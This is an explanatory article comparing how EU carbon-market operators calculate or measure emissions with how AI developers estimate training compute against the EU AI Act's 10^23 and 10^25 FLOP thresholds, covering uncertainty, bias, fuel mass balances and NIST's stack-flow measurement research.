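# Calculated and measured emissions, and their counterparts in estimating AI training compute

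## What regulators count and the two ways of counting it

The operator of a coal-fired power station can calculate its carbon dioxide emissions from the weight and carbon content of the coal it burns, or measure them hour by hour with instruments in the smokestack. Emissions regulators accept both methods. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now have a similar choice, because under the European Union's AI Act their duties depend partly on how much computation went into training a model. A developer can calculate that amount from the size of the model and of its training data, estimate it from the number of chips and the hours they ran, or, in principle, read it from meters on the hardware.

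### Why the rules need a number

A carbon market charges emitters for each tonne they emit. In the EU's Emissions Trading System, the operator of each covered plant reports its emissions every year, an accredited verifier checks the report, and the operator then surrenders one allowance for every tonne reported. The aim is that "a tonne emitted is a tonne reported", according to the European Commission's guide for plant operators, *EU ETS Monitoring and Reporting* (2022). Reporting errors therefore have financial consequences. For example, an operator that emits five million tonnes and reports 1% too little keeps 50,000 allowances that it should have surrendered.

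The AI Act sets thresholds rather than a price per unit, and the developer of a model above a threshold takes on extra duties. Even a 50% error in estimating compute makes no difference for a model far from a threshold, but a much smaller error can determine whether a model close to one is counted as above it.

A second difference is that a carbon market counts what it exists to reduce, because carbon dioxide itself causes warming. The EU's lawmakers, by contrast, cared about what an AI model can do, which is hard to write into a rule. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a precise list of the capabilities that make a model "general-purpose" is not feasible. The Commission instead chose training compute, the number of operations used to train the model, which it called an "imperfect proxy" but which developers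 can work out fairly easily.

### Training and the FLOP

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train it on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the computer runs a stretch of text through the function, layer by layer, to predict each next token. In the backward pass, it works back from the prediction errors to find how a small change in each parameter would reduce them. Then it adjusts the parameters. For large models, developers repeat this cycle over trillions of tokens. Nearly all of the work is multiplying and adding, which can easily be split up, so developers spread it over many chips (usually graphics processing units, or GPUs) that run in parallel and exchange their results.

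Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. In other contexts, "compute" can mean computing resources in general, the chips themselves or their speed, according to a footnote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. Floating-point is the format in which computers usually store numbers with fractions. Multiplying two lists of 1,000 such numbers pair by pair and adding up the products takes 1,000 multiplications and 999 additions, or 1,999 FLOP. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers repeats this a million times, which takes about two billion FLOP.

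The legal definition of a floating-point operation, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is slightly broader than the one engineers usually use. It covers "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Engineers rarely count assignments, which only store a number, and the worked examples in the Commission's guidelines don't count them either.

A count of operations differs from a speed as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. People often confuse the two because "FLOPS" is also the usual abbreviation for floating-point operations per second. The law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes this mistake when it describes training compute as a cumulative number of operations "per second".

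Nvidia's H100 chip has 528 specialised arithmetic units, each capable of 1,024 operations per tick of the chip's clock, which ticks 1.83 billion times a second. Together they can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, as calculated in the reference page *peak FLOPS*. At that speed, one H100 would take about 320 years to perform 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), while 10,000 of them would take about 12 days to perform the same number. Chips in real training runs reach only part of their peak speed, a share known as utilization, so the actual times would be longer.

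### The EU's two thresholds

The lower threshold is 10²³ FLOP. If a model's training compute exceeds it, and the model can generate language or turn text into images or video, the Commission takes that as an indication that the model is general-purpose. Officials picked the figure because training a model with about one billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute.

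Two examples in the guidelines show that compute reflects the amount of training data as well as the model's size. Training a model with 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over the threshold. Training a larger model, with 3.8 billion parameters, on only 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is under it. The threshold is only indicative, so a model that can do nothing but transcribe speech falls outside the definition even at 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of models that meet the definition must, with some exemptions for open-source releases, keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

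The upper threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, has more legal force. The law presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classes it as posing systemic risk, meaning harm that could spread widely, for instance to public health or security. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. It can contest the presumption, but it bears the burden of proof. The European Commission can change the threshold, which is still 10²⁵ in the law as consolidated on 27 July 2026, shown on the Commission's *Article 51* page.

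The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP may need to change. Under the Act's recitals, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the associated risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that a training run of that size cost tens of millions of euros and reported that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. By about the middle of 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above the threshold, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶. Training compute for the leading systems has doubled roughly every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so a fixed threshold covers more models each year and becomes a weaker indicator of which are the most advanced.

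The two thresholds cover different operations. For 10²³, a developer adds up the compute that directly contributed to updating the parameters. For 10²⁵, it should generally include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For example, if it generates 100 samples of training text, keeps them unpublished and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts toward 10²⁵. The developer need not include the compute used to test the finished model.

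Emissions rules draw similar boundaries. The EU counts carbon dioxide from biomass as zero if the biomass meets sustainability criteria, although that gas goes up the stack with the rest. In both fields, the law partly defines the regulated quantity, so even a perfect record of every molecule or operation would need correcting before anyone could compare it with the rule.

Developers work out and report their own figures. A developer that expects to cross 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks, even if training has not finished, and must give its estimate to two significant figures and explain how it was made. Some developers also publish their figures. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on two language models, says the larger took about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which is above the first threshold and far below the second.

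Plant operators also report their own emissions, but an accredited verifier reviews the report before the authority accepts it. Compute figures get no such routine check. None of the three jurisdictions discussed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* has an independent technical way to confirm that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run. The Commission can demand information and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

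Outsiders cannot estimate undisclosed training compute very well. Where a developer had published too little, Epoch AI inferred the compute of many language models from their scores on standard tests. For models whose compute it knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI also believed that another 22 models were under 10²⁵ FLOP, but could not confidently rule out that they exceeded it.

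### Calculating and measuring

A driver can find out how much fuel her car burns in a year in two ways. She can add up the litres on her filling station receipts and correct for what was in the tank on the first and last days, or she can have a flow meter fitted in the fuel line and read the total.

The receipts contain measurements, because the pump at the filling station is a meter, but they record the fuel she bought. To work out how much the car burned, she has to assume that she kept every receipt, that nothing leaked and that none of the petrol went into the lawnmower. The flow meter needs none of these assumptions because it sits where the fuel is used, but it has to be accurate. If a bad installation makes it read 4% high, its own record won't show the error, and she may discover it only by comparing the reading with the total from her receipts.

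The two families differ in whether someone measures the regulated quantity itself or calculates it from measurements of something else. An instrument can therefore change families when the rule changes. If the driver had to report the carbon dioxide from the exhaust, the flow meter's reading would become one input to a calculation.

In emissions work, a calculation-based method starts from the amount of fuel (the activity data) and applies factors for its energy and carbon content. A continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS) records the concentration and flow of the gas in the stack. Using a CEMS also involves arithmetic, because concentration has to be multiplied by flow, but both readings are of the regulated gas.

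For AI models, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, describe one approach based on a model's parameters and another based on hardware. The first, the architecture-based estimate, simplifies to 6 × parameters × tokens for many language models. The second, the chip-hour estimate, multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilization. A developer can complete this second estimate without any instrument counting operations, so it is not the counterpart of the instrument in a smokestack, although EU guidance calls it the "hardware-based approach". Hardware metering differs from both estimates because it uses instruments to record what the chips did or the power they drew. Even an accurate power meter measures electricity, which is not what the AI Act counts. The EU lets developers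 use any method, provided that they judge the result accurate to within 30%.

### Random error and bias

No method is exact, and for a regulator the kind of error matters as much as its size. Random error scatters: one reading comes out too high and the next too low, and over many readings most of it cancels. If each of *n* readings has an independent random error of typical size σ, their average has a typical error of σ/√*n*. Take a stack instrument that is off by 10% in a typical hour, as often high as low. A year has 8,760 hours, so if emissions are fairly steady the annual total will be off by only about 0.1%. (If the errors of neighbouring hours are linked, they cancel more slowly.)

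Bias pushes every reading in the same direction. With a bias of size *b*, the expected squared error of the average is *b*² + σ²/*n*. Taking more readings shrinks the second term but not the first. If the instrument in the stack also reads 3% high, the annual total will be about 3% high, however many hours of readings it includes.

Calculations can also be biased, often by an assumed factor. A worked example in the Commission's guidelines covers an image generator that took 200,000 GPU-hours to train. The calculation assumes a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and a utilization of 50%, which gives about 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, just over the lower threshold. If the chips had actually run at 40%, the correct figure would have been about 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, just under the threshold, and logging the hours to the nearest second would not have exposed the error.

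A second method might reveal an error in the first, so long as it does not depend on the same faulty assumption. If a driver's fuel receipts and flow meter differ by 4%, the driver knows that something is wrong, but not yet which of the two is inaccurate. But two figures that share a faulty input can agree and both be wrong. Whether AI regulators can learn from emissions practice therefore depends on two questions. The first is whether the methods play the same roles in both fields, so that a chip-hour estimate or a meter in the chip can check a calculation from model size as an instrument in a smokestack can check a fuel record. The second is when a regulator should require a calculation, a measurement, or both.

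## Calculating emissions from fuel

Plants in the EU that burn coal or natural gas usually calculate their carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel, according to the European Commission's guide for plant operators. The operator multiplies four numbers:

emissions = fuel quantity × energy content × emission factor × oxidation factor

The fuel quantity is in tonnes, or in cubic metres for gas. The energy content is the heat a tonne of fuel gives off when it burns completely, minus the heat that turns water to steam. Engineers call this the net calorific value and state it in terajoules (TJ), or trillions of joules. The emission factor is the carbon dioxide released per terajoule. The oxidation factor is the share of the fuel's carbon that burns, since a little stays in the ash.

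### A million tonnes of coal

A power station might burn a million tonnes of bituminous coal, a common black coal, in a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), which contains the monitoring rules for the EU's carbon market, lists default values for this coal of 25.8 TJ per thousand tonnes and 94.6 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule. It cites the 2006 guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, for both values. The station's coal holds 25,800 TJ of energy, and multiplying by 94.6 gives about 2.44 million tonnes of CO2, if all the carbon burns.

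Operators convert tonnes of coal to energy, rather than multiplying them directly by a figure for carbon dioxide per tonne, because carbon dioxide per terajoule varies much less from one coal to another. In the EU's default table, the coking coal that steelmakers use has more than twice the energy content of lignite, a wet brown coal (28.2 TJ per thousand tonnes compared with 11.9), but the emission factors per terajoule for coals differ by only about 7%. Water and ash add weight but hold almost no energy or carbon, so they lower the energy and carbon in each tonne in roughly the same proportion.

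Default values are averages, so a particular shipment can differ from them. The American table of *Default CO2 Emission Factors and High Heat Values* lists bituminous coal at 24.93 million British thermal units per short ton and 93.28 kilograms of CO2 per million British thermal units. The American and EU tables define energy content differently, so the comparison has to use energy content multiplied by emission factor. The American defaults give 2.56 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of coal, 5% more than the EU's 2.44. For the example station, the two results differ by more than 120,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. Quadrelli (2017), presenting data from the International Energy Agency, showed that the energy content of bituminous coal varies widely between countries and that many countries report a default value for it.

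### Following the carbon

The calculation works because burning rearranges atoms without creating or destroying any. Every 12 tonnes of carbon that burn completely combine with 32 tonnes of oxygen to make 44 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Carbon that enters a plant and does not stay there must leave, so an operator can add up what goes in, subtract what leaves in solid or liquid form, and convert the rest:

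CO2 = (carbon in − carbon out in products and ash) × 44/12

A mass balance subtracts the carbon that stays in the ash from the carbon in the fuel and converts the rest to CO2. EU operators multiply by 3.664 rather than 44/12 (3.667) because atomic weights are not exact whole numbers. The default values imply that the example station's coal is 66.6% carbon, so about 666,000 tonnes of carbon enter. If 2% of it stays in the ash, about 653,000 tonnes leave through the stack, which makes 2.39 million tonnes of CO2. The standard calculation gives the same answer with an oxidation factor of 0.98. The European Commission's general guidance on monitoring notes that, in both methods, a laboratory that analyses the fuel is determining its carbon content. The emission factor is that carbon content expressed in other units.

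The mass balance is more useful where a lot of carbon leaves in the product. Pig iron, the raw metal from a blast furnace, is about 4.1% carbon by the EU's default figures, and steel is about 1.1%. If a steelworks turns a million tonnes of pig iron into the same weight of steel, the metal loses 30,000 tonnes of carbon, which leaves as about 110,000 tonnes of CO2, not counting emissions from fuel and other materials. Carbon black, a powder used in tyres, is 97% carbon, so treating all of a carbon black factory's raw material as burned would greatly overestimate its emissions.

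Because carbon is conserved, the operator also doesn't need to know much about the fire. Whether the flame is hotter or cooler, and whether the boiler runs at full or half load, the year's carbon dioxide still depends on how much carbon went in, minus the little that stayed behind. Other pollutants are harder to calculate. *Efficiency and emissions monitoring and reporting* (Sloss, 2011) cites an American comparison between stack instruments and calculations from fuel data. On average, the instruments read 3% higher for sulphur dioxide, whose sulphur comes from the coal, and 20% lower for nitrogen oxides, which form partly from nitrogen in the air and in amounts that depend on the flame. The gaps in individual states were much wider for both gases, reaching 59% for sulphur oxides. Sulphur is conserved too, but calculating its emissions accurately requires good records of how much was in the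 coal and how much stayed in the ash and the filters.

The mass balance also suits carbon because so little of it stays in the ash. If the operator knows the carbon in the coal to within 1% and the carbon in the ash only to within 10%, the result is still accurate to about 1%, because the ash holds only 2% of the carbon. Subtraction gives a larger percentage error when the remainder is small compared with the amounts it is calculated from. Sloss describes the same subtraction for mercury, which is hard to measure in the stack. If half the mercury stayed in the ash and the operator knew both amounts to within 5%, the emissions would be uncertain by about 11%.

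### Where the inputs come from

An operator can meter fuel continually as it enters the process, or calculate the amount burned from deliveries. That amount is the stock at the start of the year plus the fuel delivered, minus any fuel moved off the site and the stock at the end of the year. The weights may come from the operator's own scales or, if the buyer and seller are independent companies, from invoices. Invoices are good evidence because the buyer pays by the tonne and so has a reason to dispute an overstated weight.

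The EU's rules set several levels of quality, called tiers, for energy content and emission factors. The operator of a small plant may be able to use a default from the EU's table or from its country's emissions inventory. Operators of plants that emit more than 50,000 tonnes a year must in principle know their fuel quantity to within 1.5% and have a laboratory analyse the fuel, unless it is a standard commercial product such as diesel. The laboratory should be accredited. For coal, the European Commission requires an analysis for every 20,000 tonnes and at least six a year, so the example station would need 50.

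The operator can assume an oxidation factor of 1 or have the ash analysed for unburned carbon. Graham (2016) reported for the energy company Uniper, in *Carbon trading in the European Union*, that British coal stations that did this analysis found factors of about 0.98. For the example station, the analysis would lower reported emissions by about 49,000 tonnes, so it would need that many fewer allowances. The station therefore has a good reason to pay for the ash samples, and less reason to look for errors that make its reported emissions too low.

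### How uncertain the total is

When an operator multiplies several numbers whose errors are independent, the percentage uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose that for one 20,000-tonne shipment the weight is good to ±0.5%, the energy content to ±0.7% and the emission factor to ±0.5%. (These are 95% ranges: the true value should lie inside them 19 times out of 20.) The uncertainty of that shipment's emissions is then

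√(0.5² + 0.7² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.0%

If errors were independent between shipments, the uncertainty for the year's 50 shipments would be 1.0%/√50, or 0.14%. But all 50 may be weighed on the same weighbridge. The European Commission (2021) gives the example of a coal plant that weighs every batch on one belt weigher, where drift and calibration errors are shared by the results and so do not average out. The table assumes that all of the weighing error is shared between shipments and that the laboratory's errors are independent.

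| Input | Uncertainty for one shipment | Uncertainty for 50 shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, always on the same weighbridge | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Energy content, from a new sample each time | 0.7% | 0.10% |
| Emission factor, from a new sample each time | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Emissions | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the weighbridge, so the operator would gain more from recalibrating it than from sending more coal to the laboratory. Default values can cause the same kind of error as the weighbridge. If a table value is 5% too low for the station's coal, the figure for every shipment will be 5% too low.

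If the laboratory calculates the emission factor by dividing the fuel's carbon content by its own figure for energy content, an error in the energy figure cancels out when the operator multiplies the emission factor by that same figure. Of the two measurements, only an error in the carbon content then affects the calculated emissions.

The figures from British coal stations are similar to those in the example. Graham gave ±0.5% for the weighbridges, ±0.9% for the carbon content of a single sample, and better than ±0.5% for carbon content once the stations had averaged many samples. Averaging fifty fully independent samples would have reduced the ±0.9% to about ±0.13%. Averaging real samples may reduce the uncertainty less, because they often share a sampling machine and a laboratory.

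### Natural gas

Emissions are easier to calculate for gas than for coal. Gas arrives by pipe, leaves almost no ash, and mixes so thoroughly that a small sample represents a large volume. British gas-fired power stations have their own gas chromatographs, which measure each component of the gas and so determine its carbon content to within ±0.2%, according to Graham.

The volume of gas is harder to measure accurately than its composition. For operators without better information about their instruments, the European Commission lists cautious uncertainty values of ±1.5% for a turbine meter over most of its range, twice that at low flow, and ±1% for the device that converts the reading to standard temperature and pressure. The ±1.5% and ±1% combine to ±1.8%, before any allowance for meter drift between calibrations. This exceeds the 1.5% limit for larger plants, so ordinary meters with only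 a generic rating would not meet it. Large gas-fired power stations have meters of the quality used for billing and tax. If the volume is known to within ±1%, the ±0.2% uncertainty in composition raises the total only to ±1.02%.

### Where the calculation fails

Operators cannot calculate emissions of nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas, from fuel or raw-material records. In a nitric acid plant, ammonia reacts with air over a hot catalyst. Most of the ammonia's nitrogen ends up in nitric acid, but side reactions turn a little into nitrous oxide. The amount emitted depends on the temperature, the pressure, the state of the catalyst and how well the equipment for destroying the gas is working. Nitrogen is conserved just as carbon is, but the operator cannot work out from the total how it divides between the products.

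Small changes in the share of nitrogen that becomes nitrous oxide matter because EU rules count a tonne of the gas as 265 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If a plant took in ammonia containing 100,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year, and one more percent of that nitrogen left as nitrous oxide, emissions would rise by the equivalent of about 416,000 tonnes of CO2, but the ammonia invoices would not change. EU law therefore requires nitric acid plants to measure the gas. Makers of some other chemicals may calculate it for periods when their abatement equipment has failed and measuring is not feasible. The European Commission tells them to start from the most that the reaction could emit, so the result is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

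Leaked methane causes a different problem, because calculating CO2 from a gas meter assumes that all the gas burned. A tonne of methane makes 2.74 tonnes of CO2 if it burns, but if it escapes, it causes about as much warming over a century as 28 tonnes of CO2. If 1% of the methane leaks between the meter and the burner, the true warming effect is about 9% higher than the calculated one. Comparing meters at the two ends of a pipe is unlikely to find such a leak, because the meters' errors can be larger than 1%.

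EU rules for pipelines that carry captured carbon dioxide let operators calculate emissions in two ways. One is a mass balance, which subtracts the gas leaving the pipeline from the gas entering it. The other is to count the valves, seals and other parts that might leak, multiply by an average leak rate for each, and add separate figures for venting, accidents and fuel use. Operators that use the second method must check the result against a mass balance at least once a year. If a pipeline carries a million tonnes a year and the meter at each end is accurate to within ±2.5%, the strictest limit in the rules, the mass balance is uncertain by about 35,000 tonnes. The check would reveal a ruptured pipe but not a few bad seals, which an average leak rate would also miss.

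The chemistry is as reliable for mixed waste as for coal, but the exact composition of the fuel is unknown. One truck may bring mostly plastic and the next mostly wet paper and food, which differ in energy and carbon content. The law also treats them differently, because carbon from plastic is fossil carbon, while carbon from food and paper can count as zero. The EU's table gives a default emission factor for the non-biological part of municipal waste, 91.7 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule, but no default energy content to multiply it by. The European Commission requires an analysis of untreated solid waste for every 5,000 tonnes, four times as often as for coal. Even so, a few kilograms in a laboratory must represent thousands of tonnes of waste. An instrument in the stack would measure the total carbon dioxide without any need to analyse the waste, but it would not by itself separate the fossil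 part from the rest.

Stockpiles add error at coal plants that calculate fuel use from deliveries. Surveyors estimate the volume of the stockpile and multiply it by the density. According to Graham, British stations measured density to within about 1%, and the uncertainty for the whole stock was under 2.5%. If the example station keeps 300,000 tonnes and each survey is independently off by up to 2.5%, the change in stock over the year is uncertain by about 10,600 tonnes. That is 1.1% of the coal burned, twice the error from the weighbridge. With careless surveys, accurate only to ±10%, the uncertainty would be over 4% of the coal burned.

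A bias that both surveys share causes a much smaller error, because it mostly cancels when the operator subtracts one survey from the other. If the surveyors overstate the density by 2.5% every time, the error applies only to the change in the stock, which is usually small. A shared error in the weighbridge readings, by contrast, accumulates as the operator adds shipments together. Survey errors also even out over time, because one year's closing stock is the next year's opening stock. Coal that a bad survey leaves out of one year's emissions is counted in the next year's.

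## Measuring emissions in the stack

A power station with a continuous emissions monitoring system can report its carbon dioxide emissions without knowing how much coal it burned. Under EU rules, the operator multiplies each hour's average concentration of carbon dioxide by that hour's average gas flow and adds up the results for the year, as the European Commission's *The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation* (2021) explains. If a plant has several stacks, the operator does this for each one and adds the totals.

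### From two readings to a year's emissions

The example station emits 2.44 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if all the carbon in its coal burns, or 305 tonnes an hour if it runs for 8,000 hours a year. Engineers state gas volumes in normal cubic metres, the space the gas would fill at 0°C and ordinary atmospheric pressure. A normal cubic metre of pure carbon dioxide weighs about 1.96 kg, so if 12% of the stack gas is carbon dioxide, each normal cubic metre of stack gas contains about 0.236 kg of it. To emit 305 tonnes of carbon dioxide an hour, the stack must pass about 1.3 million normal cubic metres of gas an hour. At 50°C, in a stack 6.8 metres across, that gas would rise at about 12 metres per second.

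Because the operator multiplies the two readings, a percentage error in either one causes the same percentage error in the reported emissions. If the flow monitor reads 5.5% high all year, the station reports about 134,000 tonnes too much. That is nearly three times the amount it could take off its reported emissions by having its ash analysed for unburned carbon.

The two readings also have to be on the same basis, wet or dry. Some analysers dry the gas before measuring it, while the flow monitor measures the gas with its water vapour. If a tenth of the gas is water vapour and the operator multiplies a dry concentration by a wet flow, the result is 11% too high.

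The EU's rule for filling gaps when instruments fail tends to overstate emissions. For each hour without a valid concentration, the operator enters the average plus twice the standard deviation. If the station's concentration averages 12% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the substitute is 13%, so each missing hour counts about 8% more than an average one. A hundred missing hours would add about 2,500 tonnes to the station's reported emissions.

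### Checking the concentration

Operators check the concentration reading by feeding the analyser bottled gas of known composition. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires this check daily, and the analyser must read within one percentage point of the correct value. This limit is loose because carbon dioxide typically makes up only 8–14% of the stack gas, so an error of one point is a relative error of 7–12%. But according to *Carbon dioxide emission tallies for 210 U.S. coal-fired power plants* (Quick, 2014), most of the error should cancel over a year of repeated calibrations. If each day had an independent error of 10%, the example station's annual average would be off by only about 0.5% (10%/√333).

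The bottled gas is reliable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has certified more than 19,000 gas mixtures since 1992, and suppliers use them to prepare the gases that power stations buy. A leak that lets air into the sampling line would still bias the readings downward, but Quick expects the yearly or half-yearly audits to find it.

In Europe, a standard called EN 14181 sets four checks, three of which it calls quality assurance levels (QAL).

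| Check | When | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAL1 | Before installation | Manufacturer or operator | Add up the instrument's known sources of error to see whether it could be accurate enough |
| QAL2 | After installation, then at least every five years | Accredited laboratory | Take at least 15 measurements alongside the instrument with a standard reference method |
| QAL3 | During operation | Operator | Test regularly for drift at zero and near the top of the range |
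| Annual surveillance test | Every year | Accredited laboratory | Take at least five measurements alongside the instrument and test its functions |

The European Commission points out that bottled gas is not enough for QAL2, because other gases in the stack can interfere with the reading and the sampling point may not represent the whole stack. For QAL3, operators plot the drift on a chart and act when they see a pattern, such as eight results in a row on the same side of the centre line. With an unbiased instrument, any given eight consecutive results would all fall on the same side less than 1% of the time.

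None of these procedures covers gas flow, which has a separate European standard. Operators must also check the flow monitor against recognised measurement standards "where available".

### Why the flow is harder to check

Testers check a flow monitor against a different way of measuring flow because, as Quick notes, there is no standard to calibrate it against. To calibrate it the way operators calibrate an analyser, they would have to send a known volume of gas up the stack at more than a million cubic metres an hour.

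In the United States this happens once or twice a year, in a relative accuracy test audit. Testers push a pitot probe, a metal tube with openings that sense pressure, through ports in the stack wall. They move it along two lines that cross at right angles and stop at set points, each of which stands for an equal share of the stack's area. At each point they work out the speed of the gas from the difference in pressure between the openings:

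speed = *C* × √(2 × pressure difference / gas density)

*C* is the probe's calibration factor. The testers average the speeds and multiply the average by the stack's cross-sectional area to get the flow. At 12 metres per second, the pressure difference is only about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure.

If the flow monitor disagrees with the audit, the operator adjusts the monitor. Bryant, Johnson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Improving Measurement for Smokestack Emissions*, a NIST workshop report, that the monitor can therefore be no more accurate than the audit. If testers use the same kind of probe every year and the gas moves in the same way, the monitor and the audit can agree closely every time and both be wrong. Because the operator multiplies every pollutant's concentration by the same flow, the error shifts all the plant's reported emissions in the same direction.

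Probes mismeasure flow mainly because gas swirls as it rises through a stack. The gas comes through fans and ducts and turns a sharp corner at the bottom, then swirls upward, faster on one side than the other. Only the upward part of its motion carries it out of the stack. Where gas moves at 30° to the vertical, its upward speed is 87% of its full speed, so a tester who treated the full speed as upward would overstate the flow there by 15%.

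Most US audits use the S-probe, which is cheap, sturdy and slow to clog. The tester rotates it at each point to find the angle of the swirl and corrects for it. But the S-probe cannot detect gas moving along its length, toward or away from the stack wall. When NIST tested ten S-probes from different makers in a wind tunnel, this motion shifted their calibration by as much as 5–10%. Testers can also misjudge the swirl angle while the pressure gauge fluctuates, and with an S-probe this mistake makes the measured flow too high.

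Under EU rules, an operator may calculate the flow instead of monitoring it, using the fuel and air going into the plant and the composition of the gas coming out. This avoids the problem of swirl, but the "measured" emissions then depend partly on fuel records, so a calculation from fuel is no longer an independent check on them.

### NIST's smokestack simulator

To find out how large the flow errors are, NIST built a model stack in which it could know the true flow. The model is horizontal and about a tenth as wide as a real stack, with a test section 1.2 metres across, and it uses air instead of flue gas. Fans at the far end draw air in through a cone that smooths the flow, then past an ultrasonic meter with eight sound paths that NIST had calibrated against its own flow standards. The air then turns a sharp corner and starts to swirl, as it would at the bottom of a real stack. No air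 can enter or leave between the meter and the swirling section, so the researchers know the average speed there to within 0.7%.

The tests covered the probes that auditors use and the ultrasonic monitors that most coal-fired stations install permanently. An ultrasonic monitor sends sound diagonally across the stack in both directions. Sound travels faster with the gas than against it, so the difference in travel time gives the speed of the gas along the path.

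| Method | Difference from the known flow |
|---|---|
| Ultrasonic monitor, one path | 5–6% in one position, 14–17% in two others |
| Ultrasonic monitor, two crossed paths | under 0.5% |
| S-probe with the EPA's default calibration factor | +6.7% |
| S-probe calibrated individually | +4.3% |
| Prism-shaped probe with five openings | +3.6% |
| Spherical probe with five openings | +1.3% |
| Spherical probe, not rotated | −0.8% |

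These figures come from Bryant and colleagues. *Progress Towards Accurate Monitoring of Flue Gas Emissions*, a 2018 conference paper by Johnson, Shinder and others in the same group, gives a range of 5–6% for S-probe audits.

The crossed paths were so accurate because sideways motion raises the reading on one and lowers it on the other. If the gas rises at 10 metres per second and drifts sideways at 1.5, a path that slopes with the drift at 45° gives a reading of 11.5, a path that slopes against it gives 8.5, and the average is 10. The two paths that NIST combined were each off by 14–17% on their own.

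The 14–17% figure overstates the error in a working power station, because NIST took those readings before any calibration, and an operator would adjust the monitor to match the audit. The audit's own error matters more. If testers use an S-probe that reads 5.5% high, the operator will adjust even a perfect monitor until it also reads 5.5% high, which accounts for the extra 134,000 tonnes at the example station. Calibration also doesn't remove an error that changes with the speed of the gas. In the simulator, the error of the single-path monitors varied by about 3% between slow and fast flow, so a monitor adjusted at full load could be wrong at half load.

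For large stacks, EU rules in principle require an uncertainty of no more than 2.5% in the hourly emissions, averaged over the year. If the concentration measurement contributes 1%, the flow measurement can contribute at most √(2.5² − 1²), or about 2.3%. A bias like the one NIST found in S-probes would exceed that limit by itself. The European Commission allows a lower standard if the operator shows that the strictest one is not feasible or would cost too much.

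### Newer ways to audit the flow

American electricity companies began trading allowances for sulphur dioxide in 1995, so a flow reading that was too high cost them money. According to the EPA, companies raised concerns within the first three years that Method 2, its approved test for flow audits, worked poorly in some flow conditions. In 1999 the agency added methods that deal with swirl and with the slower gas near the stack wall, though testers may still use the S-probe.

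NIST has since developed a method that doesn't require rotating the probe. A probe with five openings records several pressure differences at once, and software uses thousands of earlier wind-tunnel readings to convert them into the speed and direction of the gas. *Non-Nulling Measurements of Flue Gas Flows in a Coal-Fired Power Plant Stack* (Johnson, Shinder and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of the method in a stack where the flow was difficult to measure. Gas from two scrubbers merged and turned a right-angled corner shortly before the test platform, and it swirled at almost 30° near the wall. The gas was also wet and full of particles, which often clogged the probes.

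With spherical probes, the new method and the EPA's rotating method agreed to within 0.1%. With two of NIST's own probe designs, they differed by about 6% at high load and 10% at low load. The researchers could not explain these differences but suspected the rotated readings, because the unrotated ones agreed across all the probes. *Faster, More Accurate, Stack-Flow Measurements* (Johnson, Shinder and colleagues, 2020), a later analysis, put the agreement between the two methods at 0.3% of the flow. Agreement between two methods that use the same probe is weak evidence that either is accurate, since both rely on a calibration in the same wind tunnel. The simulator gives stronger evidence, because the researchers knew its flow independently.

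In the field test, the station's permanent monitor agreed with the unrotated spherical probes to within about 2%, even though testers had calibrated it with an S-probe. The gas in this stack swirled strongly but hardly moved toward or away from the wall, so the S-probe's inability to detect that movement caused little error. An S-probe audit can therefore be about right in one stack and several percent too high in another, and testers can't tell which from the audit alone.

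The new method is four or five times faster than the EPA's, which matters because a power station has to hold its output steady during an audit. Airflow Sciences Corporation's *Power Industry Emissions Testing is Getting Faster, Easier, and Safer* (2022) announced that the company had finished equipment for testing through four ports at once, and called this a step towards industry acceptance. In March 2025, NIST still described "presently used methods" as having errors of 20% or more, depending on the swirl, compared with 2% for its own.

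Testers can also find the flow by releasing a tracer gas into the duct at a known rate and measuring its concentration downstream. The tracer must mix evenly with the flue gas before it reaches the measurement point. The flow is then the release rate divided by the concentration, and testers can check the concentration measurement with bottled gas. In the exhaust ducts of NIST's fire laboratory, this method and fixed pitot tubes differed by about 4% or less on average.

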